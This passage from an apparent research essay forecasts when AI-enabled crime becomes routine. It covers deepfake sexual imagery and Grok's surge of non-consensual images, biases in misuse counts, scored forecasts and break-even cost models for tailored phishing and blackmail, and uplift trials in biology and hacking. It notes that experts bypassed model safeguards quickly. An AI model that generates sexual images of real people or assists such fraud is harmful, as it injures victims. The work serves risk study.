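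Even a good match could easily be luck. Three of the five misuses have clearly become routine and two have not, and there are ten ways to split five cases like that. A worthless predictor that sorted them into three early and two late would therefore have a one-in-ten chance of being right. Among seven such predictors, all independent, the chance that at least one would be right is 52%. Hand-scoring raises the chance further because the scorer already knows the dates.

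Cases where the predictors conflict are more informative. Flooding a website with traffic requires almost no target-specific knowledge, tolerates errors and is easy to check, yet offenders have hardly used AI for it. Of these predictors, only the low cost of existing methods explains this. By contrast, sexual images made without consent require information about a particular person, yet they appeared before any of the misuses in the table.

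### Sexual images made without consent

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The software had to train on many pictures of each face, and using it took some technical skill and hours of computing. In 2019 an app called DeepNude could make a fake nude from one photograph of a clothed woman. Its developer soon withdrew it, but similar tools followed, and by 2023 the forum seller described earlier was charging $1 a picture.

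In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began offering image generation and editing to all its users. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that users found they could turn a single photograph of someone into a realistic nude. Lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon cite an estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in eight days, including about 23,000 that showed children.

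These images are hard to use in testing the ordering claim because they have no obvious generic counterpart. A sexual image of an invented adult doesn't harm anyone in the same way. Counting one as the counterpart would weaken the claim, since software that could create a convincing scene from scratch came into wide use only around 2022, five years after the face-swapped videos.

As with the forum seller's pictures, the claim is more accurate if it refers to how hard the knowledge is to get. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says that Grok's users worked from ordinary photos that people had posted online, so they needed to do almost no research.

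This also helps explain who the victims were. The software at first needed many pictures of a face, which made celebrities the obvious targets. Once it needed only one, almost anyone could be a victim. The change resembles the shift claim, but the cause was slightly different. The software needed fewer photographs, while photographs of ordinary people had not become much easier to find.

The skill that the tools required explains how the misuse spread better than it explains why the misuse came so early. People who could swap faces in 2017 could in principle have used the same technique for fraud, but the best-known fraud with fake faces on a video call didn't happen until 2024. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harm that requires a specialist to adapt a model from harm that anyone can do with a public product. In their terms, the forum seller was a specialist who sold to people without the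 skill, and Grok was a public product that people could misuse without a seller.

Motive better explains the early start. A fraud fails if the victim sees through it, but a sexual fake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. Its maker also doesn't have to persuade anyone to reply or send money. Two of the other rival predictors also point to an early start, because the maker can see at once whether a picture is good enough and can throw away the failures.

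Money is another reason why celebrities were targeted first, separate from the number of pictures the software needed. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed media reports of AI misuse and recorded 22 uses of AI to make sexual images of adults without their consent. Eleven were for profit and eight were for harassment. In nearly all the for-profit cases, people sold explicit videos of celebrities or charged for "undressing" them. In the harassment cases, all the victims were female and many were high school students. A celebrity video can have thousands of viewers, so it may be worth hours of work, whereas a fake of a classmate interests only a few people.

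The surge in late 2025 is harder to explain by motive, which can't have changed much in a month. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia blames weak safeguards. In its lawsuit, Virginia argues that most major AI developers had designed their products to refuse sexualised images, while Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent". Grok's maker, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

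Weak safeguards were only part of the cause of the surge. At the forum seller's price, 3 million pictures would have cost $3 million, while Grok made them for free and could post them where millions of people would see them. The estimate also covers all sexualised images, so some may have shown invented people. Still, the episode is good evidence that a misuse can stay small for years until a popular product makes it easy.

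Restricting it again proved difficult. After the backlash, which included temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, Grok stopped letting non-paying users generate or edit images. The Virginia lawsuit alleges that the change "simply made that generation profitable", and that people could still make the images through a separate app and website. A forecaster who expects safeguards to delay a misuse therefore has to consider the least restricted product that people can easily use, not just the typical one.

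### Who is counting

Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, so their study covers the early period of generative AI. Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using AI systems' existing capabilities, and the rest were attacks on the systems themselves, mostly by researchers. Most of the misuse required very little technical expertise.

Their figures support the ordering claim less strongly than they seem to, because the contrast comes largely from how they defined the categories. When they broke the cases down by the offender's goal, they recorded 34 uses of AI to produce or spread material in bulk and only five to target or personalise it. But they counted impersonation separately, with 55 uses, and that category includes many tailored attacks, such as calls in the voice of a relative and the 2024 video call that cost a company $25 million. On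 the other hand, some of what they call personalisation is translation for readers in another country, which requires no facts about individuals.

The study also combines all 15 months into one set of totals, so it can't show which kind of misuse came first. Marchal and colleagues suggest that impersonation was common because pictures and recordings of people are easy to find online. They add that it may simply attract more media attention than other misuse.

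Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor, have the same problem. They continued to collect cases in 2025 and 2026, but they rely heavily on news reports, so a higher total for a year could mean more misuse, more news coverage of AI, or both. The databases are also broad in scope and tend to classify cases by the harm done, whereas testing the ordering claim requires information about what the offender had to find out about the victim.

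More recent counts draw on other kinds of records, and each gives a different impression of what AI misuse mostly consists of.

| Source of the count | Period | Most prominent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| News and social media (Marchal and colleagues) | January 2023 to March 2024 | Influencing public opinion, 27% of cases |
| Cybercrime forums (Hughes and colleagues) | November 2022 to December 2025 | Search spam, social media bots and other small money-making schemes |
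| Complaints to the FBI | 2025 | Investment fraud, 71% of AI-related losses |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic | March 2025 to March 2026 | Developing attack tools, 69% of the accounts analysed |

These results don't contradict each other. Victims of investment fraud complain to the FBI, but people rarely report spam websites to it. Anthropic's model is popular with programmers, so the company is likely to see a lot of programming. An order of arrival taken from only one of these sources would mostly reflect which kinds of misuse tend to get reported or detected there.

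A falling thread count can even be a sign that a technique works. On the forums, threads about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the technique had started to work, so people no longer needed to discuss it. If so, anyone who measured adoption by the number of threads would have mistaken routine use for a decline in use.

### Attacks that nobody notices

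Tailored attacks are especially likely to be missing from all these records. Suppose each person who receives a fraudulent email has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting it. If 1,000 people get the same email, someone will almost certainly report it, and a security company can then search for the other copies. If 1,000 people each get a different email, about ten will report theirs and the other 990 emails will remain unknown. The record could then show 1,000 generic attacks and ten tailored ones, even though equal numbers were sent.

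The real difference could be larger, because a well-tailored email is also harder to recognise. It could be smaller if attackers use AI to reword their generic emails, since defenders then have fewer identical copies to search for.

The bias also depends on the crime. A company that pays a false invoice will probably find out when the real supplier asks for its money, and an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid. Successful espionage, however, may never be discovered.

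A misuse may begin before its first documented case, and for tailored attacks the gap may be long. Generic misuse appearing first in the records is therefore weaker evidence for the ordering claim than it seems, while tailored misuse appearing first is usually stronger evidence against it. Voice-clone fraud is a partial exception, because early generic calls in an AI voice could also have gone unnoticed.

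Publicity creates a bias in the other direction. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and argue that people have incentives to describe even very ordinary events this way. A company that has lost its customers' data, for example, looks less careless if the attacker was exceptionally skilled. Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments with AI as a major trend. Elaborate tailored attacks may therefore get too much news coverage even while most tailored attacks go unnoticed, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

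Marchal and colleagues recommend that organisations share anonymised records of misuse, as airlines do with safety data. This would add attacks that companies now keep private, but not attacks that nobody noticed. Phishing trials could help with the unnoticed ones, because the researchers know how many emails they sent. By comparing how many people reported and clicked on generic and tailored emails, they could estimate how much the records understate tailored phishing.

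## Turning the hypothesis into forecasts

People were forecasting AI misuse long before ChatGPT, and several of their deadlines have now passed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. In February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people from universities, business, the police and government to rate crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years or so. In a March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan asked why a predicted wave of scams and disinformation had not arrived. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published forecasts in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

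### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Who | Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Criminals imitate people with synthetic voices | February 2023 | Right, with a first case in 2019 or 2020 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Attackers send spear phishing in bulk | February 2023 | Late, with large campaigns by 2026 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Spear phishing becomes a larger share of phishing | February 2023 | Unknown, for lack of comparable figures |
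| London workshop | Large-scale blackmail is harder to carry out than impersonation or tailored phishing | About 2034 | Right so far |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Cheaper text does little for disinformation | First check within months | Mostly right |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | The same may be true of spam | First check within months | Doubtful, since spammers soon adopted AI |
| NCSC, 2024 | AI helps novices most with deceiving people | January 2026 | Mostly right |
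| NCSC, 2024 | Advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | End of 2024 | Right, judging by the public record |
| NCSC, 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | 2027 | Still open |

Brundage and colleagues were right about the direction of change but mostly expected it too early. They suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language, and that chatbots might win people's trust over long conversations and eventually pose as someone else on video. Workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds were using AI to help with all of this by 2025, but the five years the paper covered had ended about three months after ChatGPT's release. The paper does present its scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts.

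It also cites a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The first widely reported voice-clone fraud came in March 2019, more than a year after the paper. Those respondents may still have been right, because AI-written emails and programs can look just like a person's work.

The London workshop rated crimes by harm, profit, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to stop. Only the achievability ratings have much to do with timing. The participants thought large-scale blackmail would be relatively hard because it needs a lot of private data and several AI techniques working together, and tailored extortion did arrive later than impersonation or phishing. They also expected impersonators who wanted money to find individuals easier targets than institutions, but the first reported case, a month after the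 workshop, was a fraud on a company.

They also had no separate category for sexual images made without consent, although people had been making them since late 2017. AI-written fake reviews came near the bottom of the ranking because each campaign would do little damage. Yet similar small schemes, such as search spam and social media bots, were among the first that forum users took up. A ranking by seriousness can therefore be a poor guide to which misuse arrives first.

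Kapoor and Narayanan argued that lies had always been easy to produce, so making this easier would not help propagandists much. They proposed checking whether reports of malicious use stayed absent over the next few months. Reports of propaganda use largely stayed absent. The first documented propaganda site to switch to AI did so more than six months later, and the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report in 2024 had not found much of an audience.

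They thought spam might be similar, because a spammer's main problem is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. But by April 2025, models were writing about half of spam. AI is worth using if it is even slightly more convenient than the old method, whether or not it solves an offender's main problem. A forecast that AI will make little difference to a crime can therefore be right even if criminals adopt AI quickly.

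The NCSC made separate forecasts for each step of an attack and each type of attacker. In 2024 it expected novices to gain a lot in phishing and other deception, and nobody to gain much in moving between computers inside a victim's network. This was about right for most offenders, since only 6.5% of the banned accounts Anthropic analysed had used its model for such movement. The agency also expected attackers to get faster at analysing stolen data, as the extortionist of August 2025 did.

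The NCSC's main prediction was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. In a later news release, it said criminals were using AI to do both. But the agency was judging its own forecast, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The NCSC's 2025 forecast about full automation may soon fail. Four months later, Chinese spies used AI for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an operation, and in 2026 AI agents did nearly all the work in one large data theft. Whether a future case counts will depend on the words "fully" and "advanced", which the NCSC left undefined. One such attack would not prove the forecast wrong, because "unlikely" on the British government's scale means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. The NCSC also expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. That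 forecast looks weaker, since a group that included two undergraduates had automated the search for new software flaws by 2026.

### From cost to date

The more successful of these forecasts considered what an offender needs besides the thing that AI makes cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan considered the audience, for example, and the London workshop considered the data a blackmailer would have to collect. A forecaster can do this systematically in five steps:

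1. List everything the offender has to do, from choosing a target to collecting the money.
2. Decide whether each task requires target-specific knowledge, technical knowledge or practical skill.
3. Estimate what each task costs per target and how fast that cost is falling.
4. Find the date when the break-even value, which is the cost of tailoring divided by the gain in success rate, falls below what a typical target is worth.
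5. Add a lag for offenders to adopt the method.

In the invented example used earlier, tailoring costs $50 per target and raises the success rate by 0.9 percentage points. Once the cost falls to $0.45, tailoring is worthwhile for everyone. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = log(cost now / cost required) / log(annual factor)

If the cost falls tenfold each year, the wait is 2.05 years from December 2026, or until the end of 2028. Half the people in the example are worth less than $79, so tailoring would be worthwhile for a majority about ten weeks earlier, when it would cost 71 cents.

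The tenfold fall was an assumption, and current evidence suggests a slower fall. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data from a marketplace where developers buy access to models. It found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score and found that it fell five- to tenfold a year.

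Other measures give a much wider range. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median listed price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. (A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long.) An older analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Better hardware alone would lower prices far more slowly, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year.

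| Trend | Annual fall | Years from $50 to $0.45 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 10-fold | 2.0 | End of 2028 |
| Given capability (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.4-fold | 3.8 | Autumn 2030 |
| Median listed price (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | 3.9-fold | 3.5 | Mid-2030 |
| Given benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 | End of 2028 to late 2029 |
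| GPT-4's level in science (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 1.3 | Spring 2028 |
| Hardware alone (Epoch AI) | 1.5-fold | 11.8 | Autumn 2038 |

The most recent measurement therefore moves the date back by nearly two years. Gundlach and colleagues' measure may be closer to what an attacker pays, because it includes the extra text that some models generate while reasoning. But their result depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. On one science benchmark, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell 1.7-fold. The wait would be 1.4 years at the faster rate and 8.9 years at the slower one. Researching a person is harder than writing a plausible email, so the cost of that research may be falling faster.

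Attackers benefit from these trends only if they keep changing models. Zhang and colleagues found that developers seldom cut a model's price after releasing it, and that prices fell because newer models offered more for the money. An attacker who has built a tool around one model has to adapt the tool to each new model, which may refuse more requests. Attackers may also prefer a better model to a cheaper one. The average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models was rising.

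Some costs, such as the cost of getting into a private mailbox, don't depend on the price of AI. If $5 of the $50 is such a cost, tailoring will never be worthwhile for more than 2.7% of people, even if the AI becomes free. The third step of the procedure therefore has to treat each task separately.

Phishing that uses public information has probably already arrived, since the system tested in Braunschweig tailored emails for about 3 cents each. Extortion with stolen files is a better subject for a forecast. The offender needs technical knowledge to break in and copy the files, target-specific knowledge to find something damaging in them, and practical skill to collect the money. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that some of the attacks they tested still cost too much to use widely.

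Suppose that searching a company's email for blackmail material cost $3,000 at that time, found one usable secret, and has since become cheaper at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured. If victims would pay $500 on average, counting refusals as zero, the search would have started to pay for itself in autumn 2026. At an average of $100, it would do so in early 2028. These dates depend on invented figures and leave out the cost of breaking in. But if costs keep falling this fast, the price of reading files is unlikely to limit this crime for long.

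### How long adoption takes

Offenders start using a method some time after it becomes profitable. The gap between researchers demonstrating a method and the first documented case of misuse gives some idea of this delay, but the gap varies enormously.

| Misuse | Demonstrated by researchers | First documented case | Gap | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 2016, when Adobe showed cloning software | 2019 or 2020 | 3 to 4 years | Unclear |
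| Tailored phishing | 2016 on Twitter, 2023 with chatbots | By 2025 | Up to 2 or 9 years | Unclear |
| AI-written propaganda | By March 2023 | September 2023 | At least 6 months | By 2026 |
| Romance baiting | 2025 | By late 2024 | Less than zero | By 2025, as an aid |
| Extortion with stolen files | May 2025 | Reported August 2025 | 3 months | Little sign of it |

The gap for tailored phishing depends on which demonstration counts. Brundage and colleagues describe a system from the security company ZeroFox that tailored tweets to each user's interests and got many people to click. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), researchers in 2018 trained another model on social media posts to write spear phishing messages. Both systems required specialists. Hazell's 2023 experiment used public chatbots, so criminals could copy the idea without building anything.

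The gap is negative for romance baiting, because scam workers were already using ChatGPT every day when Gressel and colleagues began testing whether an AI could win a stranger's trust. A warning issued only after the experiment would have come too late.

A more useful measure is the time from the release of a suitable public product to routine use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Romance scammers were using it routinely about two years later, spammers within two and a half years and propagandists within a little over three. There is still no clear sign of routine use of voice cloning about seven years after the first commercial tools. These figures may overstate the lags, since a misuse can be routine for some time before anyone measures it.

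Adding two to three years to the invented example moves routine tailoring from autumn 2030 to some time between late 2032 and late 2033. This may count part of the delay twice, because some attackers will have been tailoring messages to rich targets for years by then and could extend the method to ordinary people almost at once. But mass attackers tend to keep an old method for as long as it is profitable, which could lengthen the delay. A range from 2030 to the mid-2030s is therefore a better forecast than a single year.

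### Signs to watch for

AI's share of business email compromise is the easiest sign to follow because Hao and colleagues have already measured it, at 14% for April 2025. But a rise might reflect only better wording, as The Irish Times' *AI strengthens phishing fraudsters by making ‘dodgy’ invoice emails word-perfect* (2026) describes. Testing the shift claim would require counting the facts in each email that are true of its recipient but not of most other people on the mailing list.

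A campaign from August 2026 shows why that count matters. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that attackers sent more than a million emails to accounts departments, posing as the firms' executives and asking for nearly $50,000. Each email included an invented exchange between the executive and ServiceNow, a software company. Microsoft found signs of AI assistance and said AI helped attackers tailor emails to their recipients.

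This campaign is some of the best evidence so far for the shift claim, because it combined the volume of spam with details about each firm. Tailoring a million emails at 3 cents each would cost about $30,000, less than one successful payment. But the tailoring may have been shallow, since executives' names are usually public. A fraudster who knew each firm's real suppliers and unpaid bills would have had no reason to name the same supplier to so many of them or to ask for similar sums.

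Another sign is the gap between models and human experts. If better models match the expert in a trial like the one in Braunschweig, the quality of automated tailoring will no longer be much of an obstacle. The shift claim would also be more convincing if long profiles of a person, which hardly helped in that trial, started to make messages work better.

As the break-even value falls, tailored fraud should spread to smaller firms, so complaints should rise while the average loss per victim falls. If research keeps getting cheaper and neither happens, something else is probably limiting the crime. A rise in the share that money launderers charge would suggest that the limit is the difficulty of collecting the proceeds.

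### Three forecasts

A forecast needs a probability p, a deadline and an outcome that people who disagree about AI would judge the same way. Its Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

1. **Writing (75%).** If researchers repeat Hao and colleagues' measurement with the same detector on Barracuda's emails, they will find that models wrote at least 30% of business email compromise in the latest month of 2028 they cover. The forecast is void if nobody publishes this by the end of 2029.
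2. **Tailoring (75%).** Models working without human help will get at least four-fifths of the click rate of human experts in the first suitable trial published in 2027 or 2028. A suitable trial starts from email addresses alone and sends at least 500 tailored emails of each kind. The forecast is void if nobody publishes one.
3. **Victims (20%).** The FBI's annual report on 2028 will record at least 50% more complaints of business email compromise than its report on 2025, with a lower average loss in dollars.

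The first forecast doesn't require growth to speed up. A straight line from zero at ChatGPT's release to 14% in April 2025 passes 30% early in 2028. The main risk to it is that the old detector will miss text written by newer models.

In Braunschweig, the models' click rate was only about two-fifths of the expert's, so the second forecast requires a large improvement. But those models were small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, and a stronger system had already matched human experts in Heiding and colleagues' much smaller trial. The minimum of 500 emails makes it less likely that chance will decide the result. At seven minutes an email, the expert would need about 58 hours.

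The third forecast tests the shift claim most directly, and its probability is low because easier research doesn't help a criminal move stolen money. The FBI's figures for 2025 imply roughly 24,500 complaints and an average loss of about $120,000. A fraudster who turned to smaller firms would need many more payments, and so more accounts to receive them, to make the same amount. Even a correct forecast would not prove the shift claim, since complaints could also rise because more small firms had learned where to report fraud.

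## Choosing which uplift evaluations to run

The phishing trial that would settle the second forecast may never take place. Developers and governments have concentrated on testing what people can do with AI in weapons and hacking. Trials take money, and some take months to plan and run, so choosing one can mean giving up another.

### What the tests compare

In a typical uplift evaluation, one group attempts a task with AI, while a control group attempts it with only ordinary tools, usually a search engine. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large difference in success is probably due to the AI.

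Without a control group, the results are easy to misread. Goldstein and Sastry describe an exercise from 2023 in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but it couldn't show whether the students would have learned less from Google. RAND, a research organisation, later had 15 teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model. According to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

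It is getting harder to find a control group that doesn't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting uplift evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. If the control group gets help from AI, the trial will underestimate uplift.

Researchers can also compare a new model with one that people can already use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam, a model from the developer Reflection, or Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to estimate what releasing Beam would add, but the trial could find no difference even if both models helped a great deal. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with one significant outlier.

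Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI rarely uses the word and has applied it to differences between versions of a model, whereas RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance. Two reports of uplift may therefore measure different things.

Many tests involve no human participants. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, describes how developers tested the model on 82 multiple-choice questions about flawed laboratory protocols. Such tests are quick and cheap, but they measure a model's knowledge, not what a person could do with its help.

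### Who tests for fraud?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists six areas of testing: computer security, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. The last area includes AI's ability to influence people, but fraud is not on the list.

The biology and chemistry tests cover scientific knowledge, the design of DNA molecules, the writing of laboratory protocols and advice on failed experiments, including advice based on photographs. In computer security, AISI uses tasks that range from novice to expert level and simulated networks for a model to attack. In 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

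AISI has also begun to work on ordinary crime. It plans to measure how far AI helps criminals, including whether AI lets them reach a wider range of targets, and to analyse data on how people use AI. It has published *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have safety frameworks that tie a model's release to levels of risk. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, designed their trial around the requirements of such frameworks. The trial covers nuclear smuggling, as well as chemical, biological and radiological attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, so it would exclude a fraud that emptied 10,000 bank accounts.

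The number of participants is a poor measure of how much attention each subject gets. The persuasion study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 participants, about 500 times as many as the largest laboratory trial in biology, because an online conversation costs far less than eight weeks of laboratory work. University researchers have also run large phishing trials, but developers seem to do little fraud testing before they release a model.

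Safeguards show a similar imbalance. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They often found it much easier to bypass protections against other kinds of misuse. But more testing for fraud might not close this gap, because a request for a fraudulent invoice email can look exactly like a request for a real one, and a filter that blocked it would also block honest customers.

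### Biology on a screen

Biological misuse is a useful contrast to fraud because practical skill is a large part of the barrier, while models have already learned much of the relevant science from text. If text were all that mattered, novices with AI should do well at both computer-based tasks and laboratory work.

Novices do better on computer-based biology tasks when they have AI models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with several AI models, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds.

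Novices with AI outperformed the control group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a virology design task for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Those with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could have been due to chance. AI may have mostly helped people find the right text on the other tasks, and so gave little advantage once everyone had it. But this result is weak evidence, because part of the task's instructions was missing and some models refused to help.

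Novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and they may have rejected good ones. An evaluation that only tests novices using a model can therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve by letting the model work alone.

AISI found a similar advantage in planning laboratory work. People without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI checked some protocols in a laboratory, but a feasible protocol still needs someone who can carry it out.

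Amazon's trial, the largest of these with 527 participants, had more mixed results. People with little relevant training wrote attack plans with AI, without it, or first without it and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

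Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans did not, although the experts rated the AI's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of them, so high-quality instruction did not guarantee a much better plan. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' grades were also predictions.

### Biology at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

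The results after a second attempt are unclear. The paper reports that one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make two out of five, but gives the total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study doesn't show what novices could do alone.

A much larger trial followed in summer 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

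The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 | Biology questions and programming | Just over 17% correct with AI, about 5% without |
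| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written attack plans | Material uplift in one of four areas |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Making bacteria produce a protein | 3 of 5 succeeded first time with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

With only nine successes in total, the Active Site trial can't rule out that AI helps in a laboratory. The true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because success was much rarer than that, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

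The AI group got further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Combining the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is better evidence for planning another trial than for concluding whether AI helps.

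A good trial needs a task of the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, which leaves room for AI to help. The task in the Active Site trial met this condition but was also too hard for most people with AI. Both teams recommend recording progress at each step, so that the results don't depend entirely on the few who finish.

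### What text could and couldn't teach

Practical skill explains some of the difference between results on computer-based tests and results in the laboratory. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone than by reading instructions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

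But some of the failures came from wrong information rather than poor manual skill. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA fragments and reagents to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Better models could correct such mistakes without teaching anyone a manual skill. More people in the control group also learned to grow cells than the researchers had expected, although this supposedly depends on skills that people pick up from a mentor. The skill barrier may therefore be lower for some tasks than experts assume.

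The models in this trial are well over a year old, so its main result is a poor estimate of what a novice could do in late 2026. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It also provides little evidence about people with some training. The biosecurity review suggests they might gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

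AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell-growing task. The correlation AISI reports may arise because motivated people both ask the model more questions and work harder.

None of the tasks in these trials required target-specific knowledge, so the trials don't test the ordering claim. They do show why a large improvement on a written task can mean only a small improvement in someone's ability to carry out the whole crime. The remaining difficulty may be the lab work in biology and moving the money in fraud.

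### From a test score to a risk

The three stages in Goldstein and Sastry's PPOu framework (plausibility, performance and observed use) call for different methods. To test plausibility, experts can look for a single dangerous result before release. Trials and cost estimates measure performance. To track observed use, companies can monitor their customers, and journalists and researchers can investigate models that run on private computers.

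A failure at the plausibility stage is hard to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, an extra tool or more computing. In March 2026, AISI and the company Irregular reported that evaluators need to let recent models generate a great deal of text to find out what they can do in computer security.

Evaluators can also test for the wrong threat. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from the 1980s, when American analysts feared that publishing encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Observing how people use AI can correct such mistakes, but only after the misuse has begun, and it misses offenders who avoid detection.

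In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed examining each step of a cyberattack to find where AI would reduce the attacker's costs most. Suppose an invoice fraud costs $900 for access to a mailbox, $50 for reading the emails and $50 for writing the false one. Making the reading and writing free would save the attacker $100, while halving the cost of access would save $450. A test of how well AI writes invoice emails would therefore not measure the change that would save this attacker the most.

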